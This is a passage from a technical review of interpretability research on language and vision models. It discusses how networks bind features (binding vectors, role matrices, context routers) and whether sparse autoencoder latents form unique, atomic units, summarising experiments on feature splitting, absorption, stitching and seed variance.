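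On the structural account of representation, which some philosophers hold, a system represents a set of things if the relations among its states mirror the relations among those things and the system exploits the match. For example, distances on a map of Toronto mirror distances in the city, and drivers use them to navigate. Researchers can establish the mirroring in a neural network by comparing its states, but they have to intervene on the network to establish that it exploits the match.

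### How much binding a state contains

Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, separate information about bindings from information about features. Let $F$ record which features are present in a scene, $O$ which objects are present, and $Z$ the network's representation. The binding information in $Z$ beyond what the features explain is

$$I(O;Z \mid F) = I(O;Z) - I(F;Z),$$

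where $I$, the mutual information, measures in bits how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. If only the two pictures above can occur and they are equally likely, $F$ is always the same. A representation then contains one bit of binding information if it distinguishes the pictures and none if it doesn't.

Huang and colleagues estimated how much binding information probes could recover from DINOv2-Large, an image model that keeps a vector for each patch of the image and one summary vector for the whole. Each test image contained 18 objects in six colours and six shapes. A linear probe recovered only 0.8% of it from the summary vector, but a quadratic probe, which can multiply activations together, recovered 37.9%. A linear probe's failure is therefore poor evidence that a relation is missing. A probe that first picks out the relevant patches recovered 94.1% from the patch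 vectors. That task is easier because objects that don't overlap mostly occupy different patches. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that these results don't show that the model uses the information.

Dawlah, McMillin and colleagues (2026), in *A Bag of Concepts?*, looked for bindings, such as who acted on whom, in a readout that describes a language model's state as a list of active concepts. The readout assigns each vocabulary word or word piece a direction that, on average, makes the model more likely to produce that word or piece. In three models with 12 to 27 billion parameters, linear probes on the last state of a sentence identified who had acted on whom about 98% of the time. Probes given only the component of the state along the 16 selected concept directions were right 57 to 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Probes given random subspaces of the same size did slightly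 better, and using nonlinear probes did not change this result.

When Dawlah and colleagues trained probes on two pairs of people, such as doctor and nurse, and tested them on a third pair, accuracy fell to 28%, so the 98% is not evidence that the models have one general direction for "the one who acts". In the same study, removing the ten most active concept directions at the person's name in Gemma-3-27B-IT reduced accuracy on who did what from 99% to 74%, while removing a random subspace did almost no damage. Binding in Gemma therefore depended on these directions, although a probe could hardly read it from them. The other two models showed no damage specific to binding.

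### Ways of binding

A simple way to bind a filler to a role is to add a vector for the role. Within a single state, this fails. If $r_1$ and $r_2$ stand for the first and second object, the picture of the red square and the blue circle becomes

$$(\text{red} + r_1) + (\text{square} + r_1) + (\text{blue} + r_2) + (\text{circle} + r_2),$$

and the sum stays the same if red and blue change places. Transformers can avoid this problem because they keep a separate state for each token. The state at the word "red" can hold red + $r_1$ and the state at "square" can hold square + $r_1$. An SAE or a linear probe could then find the colour and the role vector in the first state. But the binding consists in two states having the same role vector, and examining one state at a time does not reveal that.

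Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, describe a method that does work within one state. It multiplies each vector by a matrix specific to its role before adding:

$$r = Ax + By.$$

In their example, a duck and a capybara sit one on top of the other, where $x$ is the animal on top and $y$ is the one underneath. Let the duck be (1, 0, 0, 0) and the capybara (0, 1, 0, 0). Let $A$ change nothing, and let $B$ move every number two places to the right. A duck on a capybara is then (1, 0, 0, 1), and a capybara on a duck is (0, 1, 1, 0).

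An SAE trained on such states would probably learn four latents for the two animals, because each animal has a different direction in each role. Wattenberg and Viégas call these duplicates echo features. Nothing in the SAE would show that two of its latents both stand for a duck. The tensor product would create even more duplicates, and some combinations might be too rare for an SAE to learn. Similarly, a linear probe trained to detect ducks on scenes where the duck is always underneath would learn only the third coordinate, and removing that direction would have no effect on a duck on top. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest that this could be why the best direction for predicting a network's behavior often differs from the best one for steering it, though they offer no experiment.

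With shared identifiers, two pieces of information belong together if they carry the same tag. If a matrix $A_{\text{id}}$ extracts the tag from a state, the states $t_1$ and $t_2$ are bound when

$$A_{\text{id}}t_1 \approx A_{\text{id}}t_2.$$

The tags could be effectively random for each text, as long as different objects get clearly different tags. An SAE or a linear probe might then find no signal, because no direction would have the same meaning across texts.

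Matching tags would also explain a result from Huang and colleagues. They restricted the quadratic probe to extracting one vector for a colour and one for a shape and taking their dot product, which is large when the vectors point the same way. This raised the probe's loss by only 2.4 bits, compared with a total uncertainty about the objects of 39.9 bits. Structures other than tags could also produce this result.

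### Binding identifiers in language models

The best-known evidence for such tags comes from Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*. They gave a LLaMA model with about 30 billion parameters short texts that, for example, placed Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai one, and asked which city each person lived in. Their hypothesis was that the state at the $k$-th name or country is a sum,

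$$\Gamma(e, k) = f(e) + b(k),$$

where $f(e)$ stands for the person or country and $b(k)$ is a binding vector. Names and countries have separate sets of binding vectors. If the hypothesis is right, the average difference between states in second and first place is $b(1) - b(0)$, counting from zero. Adding this difference to the first country's state and subtracting it from the second's should make the model think that Alice lives in Bangkok.

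| Binding vectors exchanged | Original answer for Alice | Original answer for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Those of the two countries | 0% | 3% |
| Those of the two names | 0% | 1% |
| Both | 97% | 99% |

The last row is the most convincing, because two edits that each destroy the original answers restore them when combined. Edits that merely damaged the states would not restore the answers. Replacing the binding vectors with random vectors left accuracy at 97% or more. Changing the positions the model assigned to the names and countries also had little effect, so the tag is not simply a token's location in the text.

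Feng and Steinhardt found the mechanism in every sufficiently large Pythia and LLaMA model they tested, but they also found a question-answering task in which a model used a different mechanism. With only two or three pairs, a tag is hard to distinguish from a record of which pair came first. Later researchers concluded that models retrieve an item by its group's place in the list, then found that this explanation fails for longer lists.

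Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, designed pairs of texts in which three possible mechanisms predict different answers:

- The base text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and asks what Tim loves.
- The source text pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and asks what Ann loves.

They copied the state at the last token from source to base. If it holds the position of Ann's group, which is second in the source, the model should answer "jam". If it holds the name Ann, the model should look her up in the base text and answer "ale". If it holds a pointer to the answer itself, the model should answer "pie".

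With 20 groups, position determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where the model relied more on the other two mechanisms. This explains why Li and colleagues' position-based swaps worked mainly for questions about the first and last groups. A causal model that combines all three mechanisms predicted the next-token probabilities with 95% agreement, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues found a similar mixture in nine models. Feng and Steinhardt's finding of additive vectors is therefore sound for short lists but is not a general account of binding.

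### Comparing distances

If relations matter more than individual states, we can compare the relations directly. Representational similarity analysis, which neuroscientists introduced in 2008, does this in two steps. For a set of inputs, compute the distance between every pair of states in one system, and do the same in the other. Then correlate the two lists of distances:

$$\rho = \mathrm{corr}_{i<j}\big(d(x_i, x_j),\ d(y_i, y_j)\big).$$

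$x_i$ and $y_i$ are the two systems' states on input $i$. For 100 inputs, each list has 4,950 distances. The systems can have different numbers of neurons, and their neurons don't have to be matched to each other.

In the two-neuron network that stores $p$ and $q$ along tilted directions, the four states are exactly as far apart as the four points $(p, q)$, because rotation preserves distances. The correlation between these distances and those in a network that gives $p$ and $q$ a neuron each is therefore 1. The method detects a match that a comparison of single neurons would miss. But the correlation would still be 1 if we rewired the next layer to ignore both neurons, because the calculation uses only the states, not the output.

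Wattenberg and Viégas discuss a less obvious match between distance and structure in BERT, an early language model. After a fixed linear transformation, the squared distance between the states of two words approximates the number of links between them in the sentence's grammatical tree. Squared distance would equal the number of links if each link were a step of length one in its own direction, perpendicular to all the others. Two words separated by two links would then be $\sqrt{2}$ apart, and their squared distance would be 2. *H-Probes* (2026) reports that, in a reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, fitting such a distance probe to more components of the states, up to 50, made the probe more accurate but made ablations based on it less targeted.

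In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) combined similarity analysis with an intervention. They trained small transformers on sequences of arbitrary tokens that followed the pattern ABA or ABB. After one example, the network saw two new tokens and had to supply the third. The outputs of certain attention heads were similar for examples with the same pattern, whichever tokens they contained.

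To test whether the networks used this similarity, Li and Webb calculated the average state at the example's third token for each pattern. They then subtracted one average and added the other:

$$z \leftarrow z - \hat{e}_A + \hat{e}_B.$$

The flip rate, the share of cases in which the network then completed the other pattern, depended heavily on the training data. One series of experiments varied how many tokens appeared in only one role, A or B, during training. The flip rate fell from 98% when no tokens were restricted in this way to almost zero when all were, although all the networks were close to perfect on new sequences of the same kind. So networks that answered equally well differed in whether a role vector controlled their answers. A plain network without attention showed the same dependence on training data, which suggests that such a code does not require the transformer architecture.

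### Months on a circle, sums in base ten

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers "What month is six months after August?" by calculating 6 + 8 = 14 and then converting 14 to February. They were testing another explanation, that the model moves six steps around a circle. Its states at the names of months suggest this because they lie roughly on a circle, in calendar order.

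Researchers used distributed alignment search (DAS) on month addition to find subspaces for the starting month, the number of months to add and the answer. They did the same for weekdays, hours and ordinary sums. In the three calendar and clock tasks, they could swap both inputs at the last token with over 95% accuracy just before the feedforward block of layer 18. After that block, swapping the answer worked instead. Probes could not reliably find a circle for the answer at that token until layers 22 to 25, well after the model had combined the inputs.

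In the crucial experiments, Feucht and colleagues copied the relevant subspace between tasks. When they copied it from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months, the model tended to answer "February". The expected answer came up about as often as Llama answers month questions correctly without any intervention. When they copied it from "six months after August" into an addition problem, the model answered 14, or sometimes 114. This intervention produced the expected sum, or that sum plus 100, in over 60% of cases. Month questions whose sums were 3 and 15 produced different numbers even though the answer to both is March, which a position on the calendar circle could not explain.

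The sums have a circular geometry of their own. For each of the periods $T$ = 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, the model represents a sum $n$ as an angle,

$$\theta_T = \frac{2\pi n}{T}.$$

On the circle with period 10, for example, 4, 14 and 24 all lie four tenths of the way round, and the circles with longer periods distinguish them. This also fits the strange answer of 114, which has the same angle as 14 on every circle because 100 is a multiple of all six periods.

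Feucht and colleagues then trained probes on ordinary addition to read the angles, and used these probes to rotate the states in the other tasks. For example, when the model is asked for the month four months after March, the sum is 7, and rotating the state to the angles for 6 should change the answer from July to June. These edits generally produced the intended answers, including in tasks the probes had not been trained on. However, the edits had to enlarge the circles tenfold, which takes the states well outside their normal range, so the rotations are weaker evidence than the copied states.

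An ablation supports the same account. Feucht and colleagues identified 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the block, that write to the subspace for the sum. Setting them to zero reduced accuracy on addition from 95% to 24%, whereas setting all the block's other neurons to zero reduced it only to 86%. The study covers one model and does not explain how the model converts 14 to February. But it distinguishes between two plausible geometries by showing that the model has a calendar circle but does not use it for addition.

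### Reality, paintings and beliefs

A binding can also depend on the situation under discussion. Given "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green", a model must store two colours for one cup and choose the right one when asked. Steele, Wen and Han (2026) argue in *One mechanism for many mental spaces* that language models store such values separately from a "router", a small subspace that selects the situation from which the model reads a value. They also argue that models use the same router for paintings, beliefs, hypotheticals and the past.

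In Qwen2.5-3B, swapping a single direction learned by DAS made the model give the alternative colour 88% of the time, and swapping four directions did so every time. Swapping a random direction produced that answer 58% of the time, as did using the difference between the average states for the two situations. The causal evidence therefore depends entirely on directions that training selected for their effect, and such directions can change the output through pathways the model does not normally use.

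Steele and colleagues' answer is that the learned subspaces transfer. They trained an eight-dimensional subspace on one kind of situation, such as hypotheticals, and applied it unchanged to others, such as beliefs. To summarise the results, they used the index

$$\frac{\text{transfer} - \text{random}}{\text{own type} - \text{random}},$$

which is 0 if the subspace does no better on other types than a random one and 1 if it does as well as on its own type. The averages were 0.73 for Qwen2.5-3B, 0.89 for Pythia-2.8b and 0.71 for Falcon3-3B. Steele and colleagues had decided in advance to count 0.7 or more as a shared mechanism, so two of the models passed only narrowly. In a further control, the source and the base had different colours, and the model mostly answered with the base's own alternative colour. This means that the subspace selects a value and does not carry one.

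Transfer makes it unlikely that the subspaces fit only one kind of sentence, but an abnormal route could also serve several kinds. These tests also always contrast reality with a single alternative, so a subspace that represented only "not the real one" could pass them all. Steele and colleagues leave open whether the routers for two alternatives, such as a painting and a belief, are distinct. Larger models provide some evidence for finer distinctions, in tests with sentences about what Alice used to believe. The learned routers for her past and present beliefs each changed only the answer about that belief, while a subspace for the stored value worked for both.

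They also found that the value a model reports can differ from the value it uses in its reasoning. They gave Qwen2.5-3B a rule that blue and green things go to Anna and red and brown things go to Ben. Swapping a subspace trained on the reported colour always changed that colour but never changed who received the object. Swapping one trained on the recipient always changed the recipient and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was weaker in Falcon3-3B, where swapping the colour subspace also changed the recipient 49% of the time. An experimenter who tested only the reported colour in Qwen would have wrongly concluded that swapping the colour subspace also changed the colour the model used in its reasoning.

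### Features and their integration

Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, proposes that networks encode two kinds of information in the same neurons: which features are present, and how they combine. For example, "surprise" suggests joy next to "birthday" but anxiety next to "diagnosis". A standard SAE has no separate term for such combinations. Claflin therefore added a component that computes

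$$\sum_i w_i f_i + \sum_{i<j} (v_i \odot v_j)\, f_i f_j,$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of latent $i$, $w_i$ and $v_i$ are learned vectors and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors element by element. (The full version also has a constant.) The second sum contains a product for every pair of latents.

On one layer of OpenLLaMA-3B, training this component together with the SAE reduced the reconstruction error by 41.3%. Most of the benefit came from the first sum rather than the products. In an earlier version, which added the component to a finished SAE, the first sum accounted for 95.5% of the correction. In the joint version, Claflin also measured how far the model's predictions shifted when reconstructions replaced its states. The first sum alone reduced this shift by 50.9%, and both sums together reduced it by 51.9%. Since the first sum is also a weighted sum of latents, its success is not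 evidence of a separate code for combinations.

The direct evidence for such a code is also limited. Claflin trained a second SAE on the added component and selected one of its 7,500 latents, which responded to combinations of formality and emotion. Changing this latent affected the model's word choices in ways that the separate effects of formality and emotion did not explain ($p = 0.027$). Claflin could not establish what the second SAE's latents meant, because they usually activated most on words like "that" or on punctuation marks.

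Even a stronger result of this kind would not solve the binding problem. If the latents record only which features are present, the latents for red, blue, square and circle are all active for both pictures described at the start. The product of the red and square latents is therefore the same whether the square is red or blue.

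## Do the parts that are found divide into further parts?

A latent for "red square" would distinguish the two pictures, and a large enough sparse autoencoder (SAE) might learn one. But it is unclear whether such a latent would be one part of the network's representation or a mixture of two. Researchers started using SAEs because of a similar doubt about polysemantic neurons, but many latents were also mixtures, or split into several narrower latents in a larger SAE. This matters for causal attribution because a part's share of influence depends on how finely we divide the network. If every list of parts can be replaced by a finer one, the claim that a certain latent caused an answer holds only relative to an SAE of a certain size.

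### Why latents split

*Towards Monosemanticity* gives an early example of this division, which is called feature splitting. A small SAE had one latent for base64, a way of writing computer data as a string of letters and digits. A larger SAE instead had three narrower latents, one for letters in base64, one for digits in base64 and one for base64 that encodes ordinary text.

In feature absorption, the broad latent remains but fails to activate on some of the inputs it should cover. For example, a latent may be active on words that start with S but not on "short", because a separate latent for "short" also carries the information about its first letter. An experimenter who ablated the "starts with S" latent would leave that information intact for "short", and might wrongly conclude that the network doesn't need the first letter there.

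Counting active latents explains both phenomena. Suppose a network represents dogs by one direction, and whatever distinguishes labradors by another that is perpendicular to it. Both directions have length one, and on a text about a labrador the state is their sum. An SAE can rebuild this state in two ways:

| Latents in the SAE | Active on a labrador | Sum of activations |
|---|---|---|
| "Dog" and "labrador", each with its own direction | 2 | 2 |
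| "Dog", and a "labrador" latent that points halfway between the two directions | 1 | 1.41 |

Both ways give an exact reconstruction, but the usual penalty on the sum of activations is lower for the second. The second way also helps when an SAE allows only $K$ active latents, because it frees one of them to represent something else. *C²R* (Jin, Wang et al., 2026) proves that both kinds of constraint have this bias. In the second SAE, the "dog" latent does not activate on labradors, which is called absorption. If there are enough latents for every breed to have its own, each can include the dog direction, and the result is splitting, where no latent for dogs in general remains.

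Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, derives a more general result for the penalty on the sum of activations. An optimal SAE never contains a latent that is active only when another one is, unless the two have the same direction. To see why, let $w_d$ and $w_l$ be the directions for "dog" and "labrador", and $z_d$ and $z_l$ their activations. We can move a small amount $\mu$ of the dog direction into the labrador latent without changing the rebuilt state:

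$$z_d w_d + z_l w_l = (z_d - \mu z_l)\,w_d + z_l\,(w_l + \mu w_d).$$

Once we rescale the new direction to length one, the sum of activations has changed by about $-\mu z_l(1 - c)$, where $c$ is the cosine similarity of the two directions. The penalty therefore falls unless $c = 1$. The move works because "dog" is active whenever "labrador" is, so the activation of "dog" can shrink a little without becoming negative. The move would fail on any text that activated "labrador" without "dog".

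Dorrell tested the theory on an SAE for GPT-2 small. None of the about 14 million pairs among 3,700 latents broke the condition on the web text that the SAE was trained on. Some pairs broke it on French Wikipedia and on computer code, typically because one latent was active in those texts only when another was. The absence of strict hierarchies in an SAE therefore results from the training objective and the training text, and does not imply that a network has no representation of dogs in general.

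The same theory implies that splitting has no natural stopping point. Whenever a state activates two latents, a single latent pointing in that state's direction would have a smaller activation than the two combined. With unlimited latents, an optimal SAE can give every distinct direction in the data its own latent, so its latents would amount to a list of the training examples.

### Stitching one autoencoder into another

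Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, tested whether a sufficiently large SAE would find the network's real parts. They call a list of parts canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no part divides further). They trained eight SAEs, with between 768 and 98,304 latents, on the residual stream at layer 8 of GPT-2 small.

To compare the lists, they moved latents from a larger SAE into a smaller one. This is possible because the latents' contributions simply add up. The method, SAE stitching, works as follows:

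1. For each latent in the larger SAE, find the latent in the smaller SAE with the most similar direction.
2. If the cosine similarity is below 0.7, add the new latent to the smaller SAE. Leask and colleagues call these novel latents, and adding them usually reduces the reconstruction error.
3. If the similarity is higher, adding the latent usually increases the error, because the SAE then represents the same thing twice. Instead, remove the similar latents from the smaller SAE and put their counterparts in their place.

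Of the 1,536 latents in the second-smallest sparse autoencoder (SAE), 657 had no close counterpart in the smallest. Adding these 657 latents to the smallest SAE cut its error by almost 10%. One of the 657 responded to the phrase "make sure". The most similar latents in the smallest SAE had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to it, and that SAE did noticeably worse on texts containing the phrase.

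This is convincing evidence that the smaller SAEs are incomplete, though few people would have expected 768 latents to capture everything. The error was still falling at the largest size, so there is no reason to think that even the SAE with 98,304 latents was complete.

More surprisingly, some latents that did have counterparts resembled several latents of the smaller SAE at once, as if the larger SAE had combined them. Leask and colleagues explain this with an example of three colours and three shapes. A small SAE might learn six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and use two of them to represent a blue square. A larger SAE can learn nine, one for each combination, and represent the blue square with just one. The larger SAE's latents are more complex in this example, so a larger SAE does not always find finer parts.

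### An autoencoder for latents

Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first to find out whether such latents divide. The first SAE had 49,152 latents. The second, which they call a meta-SAE, had 2,304 meta-latents and rebuilt each direction from about four of them. The direction for "Albert Einstein", for instance, became a sum of meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, Germany, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. The direction for "Android", the operating system, became a sum of meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

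The descriptions seem meaningful. When given the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents, GPT-4o-mini picked the correct latent from five candidates for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary SAE of similar size. When Leask and colleagues replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest ones from such an SAE, the meta-SAE performed only slightly worse.

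However, the meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance in the directions. The components scientist, German and famous also describe Max Planck, so something else must distinguish Einstein, and it may lie in the unexplained 45%. The meta-SAE is also trained to keep few units active, like the SAE it analyses. These experiments undermine the idea that latents are atomic by showing that many are approximately sums of simpler ones, but they don't show that GPT-2 itself builds its representation of Einstein from these components.

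### Changing only the random seed

A canonical list would also be unique. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 latents on a feedforward block of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order and varying only the random starting weights. They then paired each latent of one SAE with a latent of the other to maximize the overall similarity of the pairs. They counted a latent as shared if its encoder weights and decoder direction each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with those of the same partner.

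Only 42% of the latents were shared between training runs. For SAEs with 131,072 latents on a block of Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30%. In a comparison of nine SAEs for Pythia, about 35% of each SAE's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many were hard to interpret, but some had clear meanings, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. A single training run can therefore miss features that people would recognise.

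Overlap depends heavily on the choice of SAE. It decreased with more latents and with more active latents per input, and increased with longer training. SAEs with a penalty on the sum of activations overlapped more than those with a fixed number of active latents. This helps explain why Leask and colleagues, who used the penalty, found counterparts for 94% of latents between GPT-2 SAEs of equal size. They also used a more lenient test that let several latents share a counterpart.

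### A theory of atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that this evidence does not count against the existence of atomic features, although it seems to. They start from one postulate, a precise form of the linear representation hypothesis. As in their earlier work on how many features a network can store, every state is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature. There are $M$ features, at most $K$ of them are active on any input, and no strength is negative. The postulate also requires that no combination of up to $2K$ directions nearly cancels out, which makes it possible to recover the strengths from the state.

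Their first theorem, on uniqueness, assumes that every set of $K$ features occurs together on some inputs, with strengths that vary freely relative to each other. Under this assumption, no other well-behaved list of directions can reproduce every state exactly with fewer than $K$ active at a time. A list with the same $M$ and $K$ must contain the same directions, possibly in a different order. A list with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ active on some inputs.

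Peng and colleagues compare this to inventing a vocabulary. Someone who always sees a tree beside a sidewalk might save a word by calling the pair a "sidewalktree". But to describe a tree on its own, they would need a second word that removes the sidewalk.

The coloured shapes show why the assumption matters. Nine latents reproduce every coloured shape with only one active at a time, while the six original features need two. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because no shape is both red and blue and each feature is on or off. If the strengths of blue and square varied independently, a single "blue square" direction could not reproduce every combination, because it fixes their ratio. Without already knowing what a network's features are, one can't easily check whether they vary this freely.

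In practice an SAE has far fewer latents than a network has features. Peng and colleagues' second theorem, which they call the recovery principle, says that such an SAE still learns the most common features if it allows the right number of active latents. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. An SAE with $m$ latents recovers feature $i$ if

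$$p_i \ge C\sum_{j>m} p_j$$

for some constant $C$. The sum on the right is the total frequency of all the features for which the SAE has no room. This theorem requires each feature to occur without any given other feature often enough, since nothing could separate two features that always occur together.

The guarantee is weak. For example, if the frequency of the $i$-th feature is proportional to $1/i^2$, the number of features that the SAE is certain to recover grows only with the square root of its size, $m$. Peng and colleagues acknowledge this, and found in simulations that SAEs recovered far more features than the guarantee implies.

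A third theorem covers families such as "dog" and its breeds. It says that a large enough SAE has separate latents that are active for the parent and for each child. This may seem to contradict Dorrell, but the two results concern different objectives. A penalty on the sum of activations always rewards moving some of the parent's activation into the child. Peng and colleagues' SAE may use $K$ latents at no cost, so it gains nothing by using fewer. If $K$ is set too low, the slot saved by a combined latent becomes valuable again. Dorrell's endless splitting is also impossible under their assumptions, because it requires directions that are almost parallel, and these are not well-behaved. (Ordinary SAE training doesn't enforce that condition.)

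### Testing the theory

The theory predicts that many latents of a small SAE reappear in every larger one, that SAEs trained on different texts share latents, and that parent features lost through splitting return in larger SAEs. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on about 90 million vectors from each model, and increased the number of active latents from 32 to 128 as the SAEs grew.

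Two latents matched if their directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, and each latent could have only one partner. The table shows the share of latents with a match:

| Number of latents | Same size, different seed (Gemini) | Every larger SAE (Gemini) | Every larger SAE (Nemotron) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 91.8% | 59.2% | 50.6% |
| 4,096 | 87.0% | 72.6% | 69.4% |
| 32,768 | 54.5% | 48.5% | 38.9% |

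The figures of about 70% for the SAEs with 4,096 latents are impressive because each latent needed a match in five larger SAEs. If larger SAEs simply divided every category into smaller ones, few latents would have met this requirement. At 32,768, however, about half or more of the latents failed the test, even though they needed matches in only two larger SAEs. The SAE with 131,072 latents was the largest, so it is unknown how many of its latents would reappear in a larger one.

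In the larger SAEs, common latents were much more likely to persist than rare ones, as the recovery principle predicts. This is weaker evidence for the principle than it seems, because common latents have more training examples, so almost any method would learn them more reliably.

SAEs with 16,384 latents that were trained on different collections of text shared 26 to 59% of their directions. As a baseline, Peng and colleagues used principal component analysis, which finds the perpendicular directions along which the vectors vary most. At most 15% of those directions matched, and usually almost none did. The overlap between the SAEs is therefore unlikely to come only from similarities between the texts.

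To test whether parents return, they used labelled hierarchies of word beginnings, places and species. At every level of all three, single latents identified the categories best on average in the SAEs with 65,536 or 131,072 latents. For words beginning with "a", the parent did disappear and return. The table shows how often the Gemini latent that best identified such words was active on three groups of them:

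| Number of latents | Words in "ab" | Words in "ap" | Words in "as" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain the gap in the middle with "molecules", their term for latents that mix several atomic directions. At 2,048 latents, "ab" had its own latent, but its direction was roughly 0.85 times the atomic direction for "ab" plus 0.36 times the one for "a". This latent supplied some of the "a" direction, so the "a" latent could stay inactive. They explain latents with several meanings in the same way. One latent in the SAE with 4,096 latents responded to mathematical transforms, electrical transformers and the Transformers films, while the largest SAE had a separate latent for each.

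But the atoms in these calculations are, by definition, the latents of the largest SAE, so none of those latents can count as molecules, even though a still larger SAE might divide them. The dip for "a" also disappeared when the smaller SAEs could use 128 active latents, like the largest ones. Peng and colleagues conclude that splitting may result mainly from allowing too few active latents. If so, the parent's return is not evidence that size alone restores it.

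### How far the findings conflict

The recovery principle also implies that small SAEs miss features, so there is no conflict about completeness. The disagreement is about whether larger SAEs approach a list of indivisible parts. Leask and colleagues increased the size of their SAEs 128-fold while the average number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44. According to Peng and colleagues, this way of enlarging SAEs produces "molecules", latents that can be divided further, and their theory would count the Einstein latent as one. In their own SAEs, latents for different beginnings of words in "a" had a median cosine similarity of 0.144 at 32,768 latents but only 0.008 at 131,072, so the largest SAE seems to mix much less of the shared "a" direction into them. Training a meta-SAE on that SAE would directly test whether its latents divide further.

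However, when 128 latents could be active instead of 32, the share of Gemini latents that persisted from the 4,096-latent SAE fell from 72.6% to 58.7%. Paulo and Belrose also found less overlap between seeds when more latents could be active. These results don't fit very well with the theorems' assumption that the network has a single correct $K$, whatever the size of the SAE.

The matching criterion also lets a latent persist without being atomic, because directions with a cosine similarity of 0.7 are about 45 degrees apart. The "ab" molecule is a mixture, but it counts as a match for the "ab" atom because their similarity is about 0.85. The "a" latent that missed most words in "ab" would also match its counterpart in the largest SAE, so a latent can persist by this measure while it splits. Peng and colleagues' second measure, the correlation between activations, is better in this respect.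 By that measure, 60 to 66% of the latents in the 4,096-latent SAEs persisted.

The studies also differ in what they examined. Paulo and Belrose required both encoder weights and directions to match, and studied the outputs of feedforward blocks in models that generate text. Peng and colleagues studied embeddings, and suggest residual streams as a next step. The 30% and 70% figures therefore measure different quantities. The results suggest that common features are fairly reproducible and rare ones much less so. None of the studies establishes that the reproducible features are indivisible.

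### Autoencoders that keep parents and children

Matryoshka SAEs are designed to reduce splitting. Their latents are arranged in nested groups, and each group is trained to reconstruct the state by itself. The smallest group has to reconstruct the whole state with few latents, so those latents tend to be broad.

Jin and colleagues add a penalty for pairs of latents with similar directions. For each latent, they take the square root of the sum of its squared activations over a batch of texts, then add the results. Suppose 100 texts are about dogs and four of these are about labradors. With separate latents, the penalty is $\sqrt{100} + \sqrt{4} = 12$. If the labrador latent absorbs the dog direction, the penalty rises to $\sqrt{96} + \sqrt{8}$, or about 12.6. Penalizing the sum of activations would instead encourage absorption, since that sum falls from 104 to about 101.7. If half the texts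 were about labradors, the new penalty would be the same with or without absorption, so the method protects a parent best when each of its children is rare.

In Gemma-2-2B, this reduced both splitting and absorption without making the reconstruction worse. Matryoshka SAEs reduced them further but rebuilt the states less accurately.

In *Tree SAE*, Cao, Nhat and colleagues (2026) build the hierarchy into the SAE itself, so that a child latent can be active only when its parent is. They also show that activation patterns alone do not identify parents and children. One of their latents responded to time words such as "weekdays" and "morning", but it was also always weakly active on "Republican" and "Democrat", so the usual criterion counted a latent for those two words as its child. They therefore also require the parent's direction to resemble the child's concept. Their SAE found many more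 pairs that met this stricter standard than the alternatives did, although many of its latents were never active.

This affects one of Peng and colleagues' results, the 114,762 parent-child pairs (such as "jazz" and "John Coltrane") that they extracted from their largest Gemini SAE using only activation patterns. They excluded very weak activations and overly broad parents, which should remove many false pairs but probably not all. Tree SAEs have a hierarchy built in by design, so it is not evidence that the network organises its concepts in the same way.

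### Stable features and used features

Even if larger SAEs did converge on one list of features, causal attribution would still require evidence that the network uses those features. Neither SAE training nor the uniqueness theorem takes later layers into account. The question of use hardly arises in Peng and colleagues' experiments, because an embedding is the model's final output and no later layer takes it as input.

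Some of the stability may come from the texts. About 11,000 latents in the largest Gemini SAE had activations that closely matched those of a latent in the largest Nemotron SAE. Peng and colleagues suggest that different models may share the same atomic features. But two models that represent the same texts well will both reflect how topics vary across those texts, even if they use that information differently.

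Hierarchies cause a further problem for interventions. Peng and colleagues' third theorem guarantees that the right latents are active on the right inputs, but it does not fix their directions. For any $\lambda \geq 0$, the "dog" latent can have activation $z_d + \lambda z_l$ if the "labrador" latent has the direction $w_l - \lambda w_d$. This changes neither the reconstructed state nor the inputs on which each latent is active. But if both original activations are 1, setting the "labrador" latent to zero leaves one unit of the dog direction when $\lambda = 0$ and two units when $\lambda = 1$, which could have quite a different effect on later layers. Two SAEs may therefore recover the same features, in the theorem's sense, but differ in what happens when one of those features is removed.

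Experiments on language models give mixed evidence that better-separated latents are also better for interventions. Jin and colleagues' latents showed less splitting and absorption than those of an ordinary SAE, but did only about as well on a benchmark that uses interchange interventions to test whether latents control one attribute, such as a city's continent, without affecting others. Their latents did better than the ordinary SAE's on two other benchmarks, which ablate or alter selected latents and measure the effect on classifiers.

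An unstable latent, such as one that appears in only one of nine SAEs, can also have a causal role. Later layers may still read from its direction, and an experimenter can test this by changing the state along that direction.

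## Does decomposing the weights avoid the problem?

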